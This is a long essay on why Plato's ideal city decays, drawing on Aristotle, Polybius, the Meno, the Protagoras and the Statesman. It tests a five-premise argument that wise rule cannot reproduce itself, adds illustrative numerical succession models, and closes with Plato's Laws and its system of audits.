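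Kippes (2025) argues in *Utopianism and Plato's Republic* that Kallipolis "necessarily regresses" because it is internally unstable, and traces this instability to how the city persuades people. The argument draws on Jill Frank, who holds that real philosophers follow their own desire for truth. The rulers of Kallipolis instead practise philosophy because their education compels them to, and they control everyone else by what Frank calls forceful persuasion, such as the noble lie. They are therefore not true philosophers, and they cannot look after their own souls or anyone else's.

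Plato agrees with part of this. He blames the timocrats' secret greed on an education by force instead of persuasion (548b), so he knew that people do not reliably keep values imposed on them. But he also has the guardians' children learn mathematics as play, and the Muses never mention resentment of the old education. The first unworthy rulers neglect music, and some of their successors try to bring the old constitution back. Kippes has a reason to think Kallipolis fragile, but Plato does not make compulsion the cause of its fall.

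Kippes recommends instead a city whose citizens govern themselves through an education that they want and that nobody imposes. A founder could not simply adopt this design, because imposing it would defeat its purpose. Kippes thinks such a city is unlikely under present conditions but not inconceivable, and does not claim that it would last.

Kippes also argues that Kallipolis cannot serve as a model if it decays, because it makes no sense for a standard to be less stable than the things people measure by it. Kippes reports the classicist Myles Burnyeat's reply that the decay is historical, not metaphysical. Plato calls unchanging standards such as justice itself Forms, and there is no Form of the ideal city. Any actual Kallipolis would exist in time and so would decay, but the justice it exemplified would not. Similarly, an architect's drawing is not made worse by the eventual collapse of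 every house built from it. Socrates himself says that it makes no difference whether the city exists anywhere, because a person can still found it within himself (592b).

This seems a good defence of Kallipolis as a picture of justice, but it works less well for Kallipolis as a plan for a stable city. The ban on private property and the common families are meant largely to prevent faction, yet the city still falls because of faction.

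Leo Strauss and Allan Bloom offer a more pessimistic reading, in which Plato wrote about the ideal city ironically. Bloom called the city a "perfect impossibility" because it goes against human nature. If he is right, no design for a perfectly just city could last, and people should settle for moderate reforms to the cities they have. Kippes rejects this conclusion but thinks the decline gives it some support, since strict control of sexual desire proved impossible. That concedes too much. In the Muses' story, the guardians marry when their rulers tell them to, and the marriages go wrong because the rulers choose the wrong time, not because the guardians break the rules out of desire.

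### Aristotle's counterexamples

Aristotle disputes the order of the regimes, citing cases from a number of Greek cities. He cannot see why the best city should turn into the Spartan kind, since he thinks constitutions change into their opposites more often than into something similar. He adds that the later changes also happen in reverse, and that a democracy is more likely to become an oligarchy than to come under the rule of one man.

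| City | Earlier regime | Later regime |
|---|---|---|
| Leontini | Oligarchy | Tyranny of Panaetius |
| Gela | Oligarchy | Tyranny of Cleander |
| Rhegium | Oligarchy | Tyranny of Anaxilaus |
| Sicyon | Tyranny of Myron | Tyranny of Cleisthenes |
| Chalcis | Tyranny of Antileon | Oligarchy |
| Syracuse | Tyranny of Gelo's family | Democracy |
| Sparta | Tyranny of Charilaus | Aristocracy |

Aristotle's manuscripts include Carthage as a second example of a tyranny that became an aristocracy, but Harris Rackham marks those words in his translation as a probable later insertion.

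The first three cities are the strongest evidence against Plato's account. At 564a Socrates says that tyranny probably arises from no constitution other than democracy, which is the closest he comes to stating the order as a law. But in these cities tyranny came directly from oligarchy, and Aristotle says that most of the old oligarchies in Sicily also became tyrannies.

Aristotle's list does not show how common each kind of change was, because he chose the cases to make his point. He also gives no count to support his claim about democracies. The case of Sicyon is doubtful too. Earlier in the same chapter, Aristotle treats Cleisthenes as part of one family's hundred-year tyranny, so the change from Myron to Cleisthenes may have replaced the tyrant without changing the regime.

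The last four cases bear on what comes after tyranny, a question Socrates leaves open. Aristotle thinks Socrates could not easily have answered it, because tyrannies end in no regular way. Aristotle says that if the changes formed a circle, tyranny would have to turn back into the best city. Plato may never have believed in such a circle, since the cycles at 546a are cycles of fertility in plants and animals, not of constitutions.

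Tyrannies do not last, so something has to follow them. Aristotle lists the longest he knows: a hundred years at Sicyon, seventy-three and a half at Corinth, thirty-five at Athens with interruptions, and eighteen at Syracuse. He thinks the first two lasted partly because their tyrants were moderate. The tyrants of Sicyon mostly kept to the laws, and Cypselus of Corinth never had a bodyguard, whereas Plato's tyrant cannot survive without one.

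Aristotle advises tyrants to behave like kings by accounting for public money, honouring good men and leaving punishment to the courts. He says a tyrant who does this will rule for longer and become at least "half virtuous". He also describes the opposite method, which relies on murder, poverty and war. Plato's tyrant uses only the second method, so Plato never considers whether a bad regime might improve.

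### One cause or several

Aristotle's objections to Plato's causes matter more than the individual cities, because they explain why the order might not be fixed. In Book VIII, oligarchy falls because extravagant men get into debt and become poor. Aristotle replies that most people in an oligarchy were never rich. He agrees that leading men who lose their property stir up revolution, but says that the ruin of anyone else has no great effect. He adds that the revolutions these men stir up are no more likely to end in democracy than in another regime.

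Aristotle thinks an oligarchy can become a democracy without anyone getting poorer, if the poor become numerous enough. A democracy can become an oligarchy if the rich are stronger than the people and take an interest in politics while the people do not. People also rebel when a government insults them or shuts them out of office. Which regime comes next therefore depends on which of these causes is at work.

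Aristotle also complains that Socrates speaks as if there were only one kind of oligarchy and one kind of democracy. He thinks the best democracy is one of farmers, who are too busy to attend the assembly often and are content if they can elect their officials and call them to account. At Mantinea, where only representatives of the people chose the officials, the people were satisfied with the power to deliberate. Small farmers are also the largest class in Plato's democracy, but there they support a champion against the rich whenever they get a share of the money.

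Aristotle thinks lawmakers can interfere with this process. Where popular leaders prosecute the rich to please the people, he would give confiscated property to the temples, so that the people gain nothing from a conviction. He would also punish groundless accusations heavily and use surplus public money to help poor citizens buy a small farm or start a trade. These measures address the same quarrel that, in Plato's account, leads the people to choose a champion.

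Some cities also had laws to protect landowners from ruin. Aristotle says that many cities once forbade people to sell their original allotment of land, and he mentions a law against borrowing against a certain part of one's estate. Socrates wanted something similar in an oligarchy but expected the rulers to refuse it. Actual cities had therefore passed the kind of law that could interrupt the decline. But Aristotle mentions these laws as ways to keep a population of farmers, not as the work of oligarchs, so they do not show that Socrates misjudged the oligarchs.

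### History or departures from an ideal

Aristotle's examples count against Plato only if Plato meant to describe what happens to real cities. Karl Popper, who attacked Plato in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, thought he did. Popper read Book VIII as a law of historical and racial decay, which begins when the guardians fail to breed correctly. He also thought Plato saw himself as the philosopher king, and Kippes quotes Popper's claim that only Plato knew the secret of true guardianship. If that is right, Plato's law had an exception, since a city ruled by Plato might have avoided the first breeding mistake.

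The best evidence for Popper is the Muses' universal claim that a mixture of metals produces unlikeness, that unlikeness produces war, and that faction has this origin "wherever it occurs and always" (547a). But a law of racial decay would explain only the first of the four changes, because births play no part in Plato's story after the guardians have split. Hoarding, lending, soft living and prosecutions bring about the later changes, and at least two of the sons who go wrong have decent natures.

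Shorey takes nearly the opposite view in his notes to Plato. He complains that readers forget that Plato is describing or satirising "divergences from ideal rather than an historical process". He also cites Kurt Singer, a German writer on Plato, for whom timocracy recalls late Sparta, oligarchy is related to Corinth, democracy recalls Athens after Pericles, and tyranny has some features of Syracuse. On Singer's view, Plato would have put the series together from cities that existed at the same time, rather than from the history of a single city.

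Socrates' introduction supports Shorey. He ranks the regimes before he tells any story about them, placing oligarchy second in honour and tyranny last (544c), and he wants to find the most unjust man to compare him with the most just (545a). Plato's list also varies between dialogues. Shorey notes that the *Statesman* has seven constitutions and the *Laws* mentions only two basic forms, monarchy and democracy. Plato would probably have kept to one list if he had believed nature fixed the stages.

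Book VIII is partly about real politics, though Shorey's note could be read as suggesting otherwise. Socrates asks Glaucon to agree to an "unvarying rule" that revolutions start in the ruling class, and he explains each change by motives that Greek readers would have recognised. Plato most plausibly meant these causes seriously and used the order mainly to rank the regimes. The main exception is the remark at 564a about where tyranny comes from, which Socrates qualifies with "probably".

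### Polybius and the cycle of constitutions

Polybius, in Book 6 of his *Histories*, does claim that regimes follow a fixed order. He was a Greek historian of the second century BC who wanted to explain how Rome had conquered nearly the whole known world in less than fifty-three years. Plato and other philosophers, he says, had set out the theory at a length and with a subtlety that few people could follow, so he gives a short version that applies to actual history. The order is:

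monarchy → kingship → tyranny → aristocracy → oligarchy → democracy → mob rule → monarchy

He calls this "the course appointed by nature". It starts after floods or famines have destroyed civilisation, when the survivors herd together like animals and the strongest man leads them. As they develop ideas of justice, they begin to obey him because they approve of his judgement, and he becomes a king. The people let his descendants rule after him because they expect children born to and raised by such men to have the same principles.

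The kings' descendants inherit safety and more food than they need, give in to their appetites and become tyrants. The noblest citizens lead a revolt, and the grateful people put them in charge. But the nobles' children have never known misfortune or lived as other people's equals, and they turn aristocracy into oligarchy. The people then overthrow the oligarchs and establish a democracy, which works well as long as some citizens remember what came before.

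The founders' grandchildren are so used to freedom that they no longer value it. Rich men who want power ruin their estates to bribe the public, which learns to live at other people's expense. The public then follows a bold leader whose poverty has kept him out of office, and violence continues until the people find a master again.

Polybius explains decline without a nuptial number. His heirs go wrong because they lack the experiences that taught their parents or grandparents what to value, much as Plato's miser cannot pass on the fear that made him save. The two writers also agree that democracy follows oligarchy and ends under one man. They disagree about tyranny, which Polybius places early, between kingship and aristocracy. Of the seven changes Aristotle lists, only the one at Sparta fits Polybius's order, and none is a step in Plato's.

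Polybius admits that someone who understands the cycle may misjudge how long a change will take, but he thinks such a person will seldom be wrong about which form comes next, unless anger or envy affects his judgement. A forecast without a date is hard to refute, because a city that has not changed yet may still do so. However, a change to a regime other than the one predicted would refute it, and the three oligarchies that became tyrannies changed in this way.

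Polybius is slightly more hopeful than the Muses that a better design could last. He compares the faults of simple constitutions to rust in iron and worms in timber, which destroy the material even if nothing outside harms it. Lycurgus, the legendary lawgiver of Sparta, therefore combined kingship, aristocracy and democracy. Fear of the people restrained the kings, and fear of the elders kept the people from despising the kings. Polybius says this arrangement preserved liberty longer than any other on record. Plato had used Sparta as his model for the first regime below the ideal.

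Rome reached a similar mixture through trial and error, but Polybius still expects it to decline. *Polybius on the Roman Constitution* discusses the scholar Zancan's objection that Polybius contradicted himself, because a closed circle of regimes has no logical place for decadence. The contradiction may be less serious than Zancan thought, since the circle rules out only a final decline. Every good regime in it still turns into a worse one before something better replaces it.

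Polybius leaves Athens out of his comparison of constitutions. He says that neither Athens nor Thebes grew in the normal way, and he attributes their brief success to chance. The omission helps his theory, because the changes at Athens do not follow his order. After the tyranny of Peisistratus and his sons ended in 510 BC, the Athenians soon set up a democracy, with no lasting aristocracy in between. Oligarchs took power in 411 BC and again in 404 BC, after Sparta had defeated the city. Later writers called the second group the Thirty Tyrants, but its members owed their position to Sparta and had never been champions of the people.

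The democrats regained control both times, the second in 403 BC. The restored democracy was nearly thirty years old when Plato wrote the *Republic*, and it survived until 322 BC, when Macedon defeated Athens and restricted citizenship to men with enough property. Democracy at Athens gave way to oligarchy three times and never to the kind of tyrant Plato describes, which fits Aristotle's claim about democracies better than Plato's.

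## The argument that wise rule cannot reproduce itself

Kallipolis falls in an unusual way, through marriage festivals held at the wrong time. A more general argument leads to the same result without the festivals or the nuptial number. Plato never sets it out in one place, but a reader can assemble it from the *Republic* and two of his other dialogues, the *Meno* and the *Protagoras*:

1. A city has wise government only while wise people govern it.
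2. Wise people do not reliably have wise children.
3. Teaching does not reliably make anyone wise, and the most gifted pupils are the easiest to corrupt.
4. Only wise people can recognise wisdom in others, so nobody else can correct a bad choice of ruler.
5. Rulers die, so the city has to choose new ones for as long as it lasts.

If all this is true, it seems that wise government must eventually end and that nobody will be able to restore it. Each premise has some evidence for it and faces an objection. Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion needs a further assumption, either that a failed succession is permanent or that the city must fill every office however poor the candidates are.

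### Why wise rule needs wise people

Kallipolis is wise only through its rulers, who understand the reasons for its laws. Without that understanding, presumably nobody could adapt the laws to situations the founders did not foresee.

In the *Politics* (III.15), Aristotle asks whether the best man or the best laws should rule. Laws give only general rules, but they have no passions, whereas anger can distort any man's judgement. For cases that the laws cannot settle, he suggests relying on a large group. Each member is inferior to the wise man, but together they can judge better, just as a feast to which many people contribute is better than one that a single person provides. A large group is also harder to corrupt. If he is right, a city might govern itself wisely without any wise citizens.

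Aristotle says this holds only if the members are free men who never break the law, or at least if most of them are good men and good citizens. So the city must still replace each generation of good people with another. It needs more of them than Kallipolis does, though they can be less exceptional.

Kallipolis already benefits somewhat from having several rulers. Hankins, in *Was Plato a Monarchist?*, points out that they reach decisions by discussion and that the popular idea of a single philosopher-king is a mistake. But these rulers learned the same things from the same teachers, so they will tend to make the same errors, and their number protects them less than Aristotle's comparison with water suggests.

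The *Meno* contains another objection. Socrates notices that people can act rightly without knowledge (96e) if they have true opinions. A ruler with true opinions would govern as well as a wise one for as long as he kept them. In the *Republic*, however, Socrates tests future rulers because people lose true beliefs easily. True opinion might therefore sustain good rule for one or two generations, but probably not for many.

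### The sons of good men

Earlier in the *Meno* (93c–94e), Socrates asks Anytus, an Athenian politician who later helped to prosecute him, whether good men know how to pass on their goodness. Themistocles, who led Athens against the Persians, had his son Cleophantus taught to throw a javelin while standing on a horse. Anytus agrees that there was nothing wrong with the boy's nature, but that nobody ever thought him as good a man as his father. Aristides gave his son the best schooling in Athens, but the son turned out no better than anyone else. Pericles had his two sons trained in riding, music and gymnastics. Thucydides, a rival of Pericles and not the historian, made his sons the best wrestlers in the city. Socrates argues that if goodness could be taught, these fathers, who paid for lessons in wrestling and riding, would surely have taught it to their sons, which would have cost them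 nothing.

In Plato's *Protagoras* (319e–320b, trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates makes the same point in front of Pericles' sons, who he says wander about "like sacred oxen" in the hope of picking up excellence by chance. Pericles was also guardian to Cleinias, the younger brother of the brilliant and notorious politician Alcibiades. Pericles feared that Alcibiades would corrupt the boy, so he placed him with another family. Within six months Cleinias was back with his brother, because his guardians did not know what to do with him.

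Socrates uses these stories to question whether goodness can be taught. They also count against inheritance, because a boy who inherited his father's goodness would not have needed lessons. But they are weak evidence about how much birth contributes, because Socrates picks sons who disappointed people and compares them with some of the most admired men in Athenian history. Very tall fathers usually have sons shorter than themselves, even though height runs in families, and the same could be true of political judgement.

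Protagoras, a famous teacher who claimed to make people better citizens, has a different explanation (327a–328d). He imagines a city that could survive only if everyone played the flute, so that all the citizens constantly taught one another. The best players' sons would be no more likely than other boys to become the best, because natural aptitude varies. Yet even the worst would play well compared with someone who had never learned. Similarly, he says, the most unjust man in Athens would seem just beside people who had grown up without laws or education. He adds that the sons of the sculptor Polycleitus do not match their father, which does not prove that nobody can teach sculpture.

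Protagoras therefore agrees that talent does not follow families, which supports the premise about birth. But his explanation also suggests that rulers could solve the problem by looking for gifted children in every household rather than relying on their own, as the myth of the metals requires the rulers of Kallipolis to do. Protagoras's defence of teaching helps Kallipolis less, because even if teaching raises everyone's standard, the city needs a few people to reach a very high one.

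### Gifted pupils and bad company

In Book VI of the *Republic*, Plato explains why so few gifted people become philosophers. Socrates says that the right nature is rare and that its own gifts help to ruin it. He compares it to plants and animals, which suffer more from the wrong food, season or place the more vigorous they are. In the same way, he argues, a bad education makes the best natures worse than ordinary ones. Great crimes come from corrupted vigorous natures, because weak natures never do anything great, whether good or bad (491d–e).

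Socrates blames the public for this corruption, though many Athenians blamed sophists, paid teachers such as Protagoras. When a crowd in the assembly, the courts, the theatre or an army camp roars its approval or anger, a young man learns to admire and despise the same things as the crowd. If the shouting fails to persuade him, the public can fine him, take away his rights or put him to death (492b–d).

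Socrates imagines a gifted boy who is also rich, handsome and well born. His relatives and fellow citizens flatter him because they want to use his future power. If someone gently tells him that he lacks sense and must work like a slave to get it, he will hardly listen. If he does listen, the flatterers will do anything to keep him, including prosecuting his adviser (494b–e). Shorey thinks Plato has Alcibiades in mind.

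The few who remain philosophers mostly do so by luck, which no city could rely on for its succession. Exile keeps one man away from the people who would corrupt him, and another grows up in a town too small for its politics to interest him. Socrates' friend Theages stays with philosophy because he is too ill for public life (496b–c).

However, Socrates is describing the cities of his own time. He says that the same nature will grow to complete excellence "if it receives the proper teaching" (492a), and Kallipolis exists partly to provide that teaching. So the passage gives little reason to expect a first failure there and is more relevant to what happens afterwards. Once bad rulers control education, the most gifted children should turn out worst, and the city loses the people best able to restore it. This is gloomier than Book VIII, where some gold and silver guardians still try to lead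 the others back to the old constitution.

### Two rulers' sons

Dionysius the Elder, tyrant of Syracuse in Sicily, died in 367 BC and left his power to his son, Dionysius II. Plutarch, in *Dion*, a biography written more than four centuries later, says that the father had kept the boy shut up at home because he feared that a wise son would plot against him. The boy spent his time making little wagons, lampstands and wooden furniture. The elder Dionysius, who was not wise himself, did not want a wise heir, because he could keep power only if nobody around him was able enough to take it.

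Dion, the brother of one of the late tyrant's wives, thought that education could still save the new ruler, Dionysius, and persuaded him to invite Plato to Syracuse. At first the plan seemed to work. Banquets became modest, and the palace filled with dust from people drawing geometrical figures. When a herald prayed for the tyranny to last, Dionysius told him to stop cursing them. His courtiers were alarmed. They had already had Philistus, an old supporter of the tyranny, recalled from exile as a counterweight to Plato. Now they told Dionysius that Dion was using Plato's teaching to bewitch him into giving up power, so that Dion could take it and pass it to his sister's children. After seeing a letter in which Dion had asked the Carthaginians not to negotiate without him, Dionysius put Dion on a boat to Italy.

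The courtiers behaved almost exactly as Socrates predicts a gifted youth's flatterers will. But Plato had probably finished the *Republic* some years before this visit, so the passage is probably not a record of it. Plutarch reports that Dion had grown up under the elder Dionysius, amid luxury and fear, yet took to philosophy as soon as he met Plato on an earlier visit. Plato had failed with one member of the court and succeeded with another, which suggests that teaching can work, but not reliably.

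Marcus Aurelius, a Stoic philosopher who ruled Rome from AD 161 to 180, is a much closer example of a wise ruler with an unworthy heir. According to the *Marcus Aurelius* in the *Historia Augusta*, a late Roman collection of biographies that contains a good deal of invention, he was always quoting Plato's remark that states prosper when philosophers are kings or kings are philosophers. The story may be false, but nobody doubts that Marcus took philosophy seriously or that his son Commodus ruled badly.

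Ancient writers disagree about why Commodus went wrong, but in both accounts discussed here a careful education was not enough. Sententiae Antiquae's *A Failure of Education* (2017) translates the same collection's life of Commodus, which names his teachers of Greek, Latin and rhetoric and calls them useless. The biographer describes him as cruel and dishonest from early childhood, and blames either his nature or the people who looked after him in the palace. Herodian, who lived through the reign, gives him a better start in his *History of the Roman Empire* (translated in 1961). He says that Marcus brought scholars from all over the empire to teach his son, and that Commodus followed his father's advisers for several years after Marcus died. Then Perennis, the commander of his guard, encouraged him to drink and leave the work of government to others. An assassin who shouted that the senate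 had sent him made Commodus hate the whole senate.

Marcus could still have chosen someone else. The *Historia Augusta* claims that he foresaw what his son would become, though this may be hindsight. He nevertheless made Commodus consual before the legal age and then gave him a share of his own powers. Herodian says that Marcus preferred modest and moderate husbands for his daughters to rich or aristocratic ones, but he did not apply this standard to his heir. Commodus boasted to the soldiers that he was born to the empire rather than adopted into it. Each of the four emperors before Commodus, including Marcus, had been adopted by an earlier emperor, though none of the adopting emperors had a living son.

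Aristotle had described this difficulty five centuries earlier. If a king's children are no better than anyone else, letting them succeed him will do harm. A defender of kingship may answer that the king need not hand his power to them, but Aristotle thinks this is too much to ask of human nature. Kallipolis avoids the problem because its rulers do not know which children are theirs. Syracuse and Rome are therefore not tests of Plato's arrangements, since both heirs inherited their positions without having to pass anything like the guardians' trials.

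### Who can recognise a wise ruler

Hankins stresses that selection in Kallipolis is entirely top-down, so a producer's child can rise only if the rulers first recruit him into the military class. If they overlook him, nobody else can put him forward.

Plato excludes everyone else because he thinks they cannot tell a philosopher from an imitation. Socrates compares the sophists to the keeper of a large, strong animal. The keeper learns which sounds calm it and which enrage it, then calls whatever it likes good and whatever it dislikes bad (493a–c). The public believes in many beautiful things but not in beauty itself, so it is bound to disapprove of philosophers. Impostors take the philosophers' place, and Socrates compares them to a bald little tinker, newly rich and just freed from his chains, who takes a bath, puts on a new cloak and marries his master's daughter because she is poor and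 abandoned (495e).

This argument is persuasive about choosing a ruler in advance, but people can often judge a ruler by his results. They don't need to know how to rule to see that taxes have doubled or that innocent people are in prison. The Romans knew little about Commodus when he first arrived, and they threw flowers at him because they wrongly expected him to govern like his father. The Syracusans had already lived under Dionysius II when he sent Dion away, and according to Plutarch the prospect of a revolution cheered them.

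But people who can recognise a bad ruler also need a way to remove him. Aristotle says that a king who governs under law should have enough guards to overpower individuals but not enough to overpower the people. He recalls that when a Dionysius asked the Syracusans for guards, somebody advised them to grant only that many. In Kallipolis the guardians are the only soldiers, so outsiders may notice a bad choice of ruler but cannot correct it. The premise is therefore more plausible if it concerns power as well as knowledge.

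### Repeating the choice for ever

Even a small risk becomes serious if a city takes it often enough. Suppose, for illustration, that each succession has a 1% chance of failing and that one failure ends wise rule for good. The chance that wise rule survives *n* successions is then 0.99ⁿ, which falls to almost exactly one half after 69 successions. If successions are about fifty years apart, that takes nearly 3,500 years.

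This calculation assumes that the risk stays the same. Plato hopes it will shrink, because good education and good natures are supposed to improve each other. If the risk started at 1% and halved with each succession, the risks would add up to 2%, and the city would have at least a 98% chance of lasting forever. An endless series of successions therefore does not guarantee failure.

The other assumption, that failure is permanent, is just as important. A second invented example allows the city to recover. Let *g* be the share of rulers who are fit to rule, and suppose that a whole generation of them retires together. Good rulers educate children well, so the share of fit candidates in the next generation is 0.9*g*. Fit candidates always pass the tests. Good rulers are also good examiners, so the chance that they catch an unfit candidate is 0.95*g*. The share of fit rulers in the next generation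 is the number of fit candidates who pass, divided by everyone who passes:

next *g* = 0.9*g* / (0.9*g* + (1 − 0.9*g*)(1 − 0.95*g*))

If half of the rulers are fit, 45 of every 100 candidates are fit and 55 are not. The examiners catch about 26 of the unfit candidates and miss 29, so 45 of the 74 who become rulers, or 61%, are fit. If only 10% of the rulers are fit, 9 of every 100 candidates are fit, and the examiners catch about 9 of the other 91, so slightly less than 10% of the next rulers are fit. The share of fit rulers rises over time to about 99% if it starts above roughly 12%, and falls towards zero if it starts below that.

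Suppose that rulers who are all fit face a disastrous generation, like the children of the mistimed marriages, in which only 5 candidates in 100 are fit. All five pass, and because the examiners catch 95% of the other 95, about five unfit candidates pass too. Roughly half of the new rulers are therefore fit, but only about ten candidates have passed instead of the usual ninety or so. The city recovers if it can leave the remaining posts empty. If it has to fill them all, it must take nearly everyone, and only 5% of its rulers are fit. In the table, the city that fills every post does so only once, then returns to the normal tests.

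| Generation | Fit rulers, posts left empty | Fit rulers, every post filled |
|---|---|---|
| Before the bad generation | 100% | 100% |
| Bad generation in office | 51% | 5% |
| One generation later | 63% | 4.7% |
| Two later | 76% | 4.4% |
| Three later | 89% | 4.2% |
| Four later | 96% | 3.9% |
| Five later | 99% | 3.6% |

The same shock thus leads to opposite results, depending on whether the city can do without some of its rulers for a generation. In Book VIII, the older guardians appoint the best of the unworthy children, and Plato does not mention leaving posts empty. Leaving some empty might have been practical, because the rulers of Kallipolis take turns governing and spend most of their time on philosophy. A tenth of the usual number could perhaps have managed by serving longer turns.

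A few gifted outsiders would also help. If 1% of candidates turn out fit no matter who is ruling, as the myth of the metals allows when it puts gold in any family, the dividing line disappears and the city recovers from any starting point. However, a city that starts with 5% of its rulers fit needs 22 generations before most rulers are fit again. This version still assumes that bad examiners never reject a fit candidate, which is optimistic, because the rulers of Plato's timocracy deliberately keep clever men out of office.

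### What is special about relying on wisdom

Every regime has to replace its rulers, and none does so perfectly. For Aristotle, this includes rule by good men. In his short history of early governments, men of equal merit replaced the first kings, but the ruling class soon deteriorated and enriched itself from the public treasury.

Other regimes use qualifications that are easier to check. Officials in an oligarchy can find out how much property a candidate has, and courtiers in a hereditary monarchy usually know who the king's eldest son is. A dull official can do this as well as a clever one, so these methods work as well in the tenth generation as in the first, whatever sort of ruler they produce. In Kallipolis, candidates must be wise, and their teachers and examiners need wisdom themselves to develop and recognize it. One bad generation of rulers therefore leaves fewer good candidates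 and makes examiners worse at identifying them.

The second example shows how much this matters. If even unfit examiners caught 95% of unfit candidates, a city with only 5% fit rulers would have 49% in the next generation. It would no longer matter much that bad rulers also educate children badly. A test that did not depend on its examiners' wisdom would do more for the city than a better school, but Plato does not think such a test of wisdom exists.

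Most regimes also demand less of their rulers. Herodian reports that after Commodus left the Danube for the pleasures of Rome, his commanders there soon defeated most of the tribes and paid the rest to keep the peace. The empire lasted for centuries after him, and its armies and provincial governors could do much of their work under a bad emperor, just as a city with good laws can survive a mediocre official. Kallipolis, however, remains the city Plato described only while philosophers govern it, so it would end under merely competent rulers, even if most of its citizens noticed no change.

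## Plato's later substitutes for wise successors

Plato wrote the *Statesman* and the *Laws* after the *Republic*, and in both he plans for a city that may have no philosopher ready to take over. In the *Statesman*, written law substitutes for a wise ruler, though such a ruler would govern better. The *Laws*, his last and longest dialogue, adds elections, audits and a council that studies what the laws are for.

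### Law as the second-best course

In Plato's *Statesman* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1925), the main speaker, a visitor from the Greek city of Elea in Italy, argues that a wise and kingly man should have more authority than any law (294a–c). A law gives everyone the same order, he says, but people and their actions differ, and human life is always changing. He compares law to a stubborn, ignorant man who lets nobody question his orders, even when somebody has thought of something better. A good ship's captain, he argues, watches for what the ship needs at each moment and treats his knowledge of sailing, rather than written rules, as his law (297a).

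The visitor also describes a doctor who leaves written instructions for his patients when he goes abroad (295b–e). If he comes home early and finds their condition changed, it would be ridiculous for him to stick to them. But while he is away, the patients do best to follow his instructions. A city whose wise ruler has died is permanently in the position of patients whose doctor is away.

The visitor concedes that a city would completely destroy the arts of medicine and navigation if it made doctors and captains obey a fixed code for ever and punished anyone who looked into the subject further (299b–e). He still thinks it would be worse if officials broke the code for money or to do someone a favour (300a). The second-best course is therefore to let no individual or crowd act against the laws (300b–c).

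Cities need this second-best course because they do not produce kings as hives do (301d–e). The queen bee, whom the Greeks took for a king, stands out from the other bees at once. No human ruler is so obviously superior in body and mind, so people have to meet and write laws that follow the tracks of the best constitution. The comparison also suggests that even if a natural king were born, his fellow citizens might not recognise him. An ordinary official, however, can usually tell whether someone has broken a written rule.

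Klosko (2008), in *Knowledge and Law in Plato's Laws*, thinks the *Statesman* leaves out a reasonable middle course, letting people without philosophical knowledge discuss their laws and try to improve them. On his reading, the laws of ordinary cities must never change, because Plato trusted politics too little to distinguish changing a law from breaking it. Such a city would avoid corrupt amendments but keep every mistake its lawgiver made.

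### Why nobody may rule unchecked

In Plato's *Laws* (trans. R. G. Bury, 1926), three old men on Crete design a constitution for a new colony called Magnesia. They are Clinias of Crete, Megillus of Sparta and an unnamed Athenian, who does most of the talking. In Book III, the Athenian says that too much power upsets a soul, just as too much sail upsets a ship and too much food upsets a body. He adds that no mortal soul can hold the highest power while young and answerable to nobody without filling with folly (691c–d).

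His evidence comes from three early Greek kingdoms. The lawgivers of Argos and Messene relied on oaths to restrain their kings, who broke them. Sparta survived because it divided power three times. It had two kings instead of one, then added twenty-eight elders with a say equal to the kings' in the most important matters, and finally the ephors, a board of officials who restrained both. Sparta, the model for timocracy in the *Republic*, is used here as an example of a lasting constitution.

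The Athenian tells a story of failed succession in Persia, which was ruled by a single king (694c–695e). Cyrus, who built the empire, spent his life on campaign and left the women and eunuchs of the palace to raise his sons, and they let nobody oppose the boys. After Cyrus died, his son Cambyses killed his own brother and then lost the throne through drink and stupidity. Darius, who was not a king's son and had no such upbringing, restored the empire. But he gave his heir, Xerxes, the same upbringing Cambyses had received.

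The Athenian admits that he is partly guessing, and the story is too neat to be good history. Unlike the examples of famous Athenians' sons, though, it shows a ruler, Darius, repeating a failure he had already seen. When a kingdom depends on one man's ability, nothing can make him pay attention to his successor.

In Book IX, the Athenian gives a more general reason for the rule of law (875a–d). People find it hard to understand that true statesmanship looks after the common interest, and that individuals also gain when it does. Even a man who understood this perfectly would put his own advantage first if he controlled the city and answered to nobody. The Athenian adds that if someone were born fit to rule by divine grace, no law should govern him, because no law is mightier than knowledge. But such a nature exists nowhere, "except in small degree", so the city must choose law.

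These two claims seem to conflict, because according to the first, power can corrupt a man who knows what is best, and according to the second, a man with knowledge needs no restraint. They are compatible if the first man understands a principle but still has strong desires, while the second man's reason also governs his desires. The city would struggle to tell the two men apart until one had held power, which is a good reason to restrain both.

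### Officials who examine one another

Magnesia therefore has many officials with limited powers. The most important are the thirty-seven Law-wardens, who guard the laws and may serve until they are seventy. A council of 360 handles daily business, with a twelfth of its members on duty each month. To fill it, the citizens elect 180 candidates from each of four property classes, and a lottery reduces each group to 90. The Athenian distrusts lotteries, but he uses one here because ordinary citizens would otherwise be discontented (757e).

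Almost every official has to face an audit. In Book XII the auditors must be better men than the officials they judge, and the Athenian concedes that such men are hard to find (945b–948b). Each citizen names the man over fifty, other than himself, whom he thinks best in every way. The citizens then keep the half with the most votes and vote again until three are left. They appoint twelve auditors in the first year and three in each later year, and an auditor serves until he is seventy-five.

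The auditors investigate every office and post their verdicts in the marketplace. An official who thinks a verdict unjust can appeal to a court of selected judges. If he wins, he may prosecute the auditors, and if he loses, he pays double. Any citizen can also prosecute an auditor who has turned bad since his election. The case goes to a court of Law-wardens, other auditors and selected judges, and an accuser who wins less than a fifth of the votes pays a fine. So the Athenian has the people at the top judge one another instead of looking for a perfect auditor to put above all the rest.

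Plato compares the audit to the ropes and braces that hold a ship together. If the audit fails, the offices stop working towards the same end, the city splits into many, and faction soon destroys it (945c–e). Kallipolis, which fell through faction, had no such audit.

These elections assume that ordinary people can recognise a good man, which the *Republic* largely denies. The Athenian says that most people, though far from good themselves, can judge whether others are good or bad, and that even many very wicked people have a "divine and correct intuition" about it (950b–c). He is talking about a city's reputation abroad, but the elections would make little sense unless voters had a similar ability. Their task is also easier than the one the *Republic* sets, because they have to identify a decent and capable man, not a philosopher.

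### The painter and his successor

Audits can catch an official who takes bribes, but they cannot correct a badly written law. The Athenian addresses this problem by comparing the lawgiver to a painter who wants his picture to become more beautiful over time and never less so (769a–770b). Painters never seem to finish adding and removing colour. But this painter will die, and his work will not last long unless he leaves a successor who can repair the picture as it fades and correct the faults he left in it. A lawgiver would likewise be a fool to think he had left nothing for others to correct.

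The three old men must therefore "make legislators" of the Law-wardens, as well as write laws for them to guard. The Athenian tells these younger men directly that their aim should be for every citizen to spend his life acquiring the excellence of soul that belongs to a human being, by whatever study, habit or way of living produces it (770b–e). He adds that they should let the city fall, or go into exile, rather than accept a constitution that makes people worse. The successors inherit an outline and a purpose, and they may change the details to serve that purpose.

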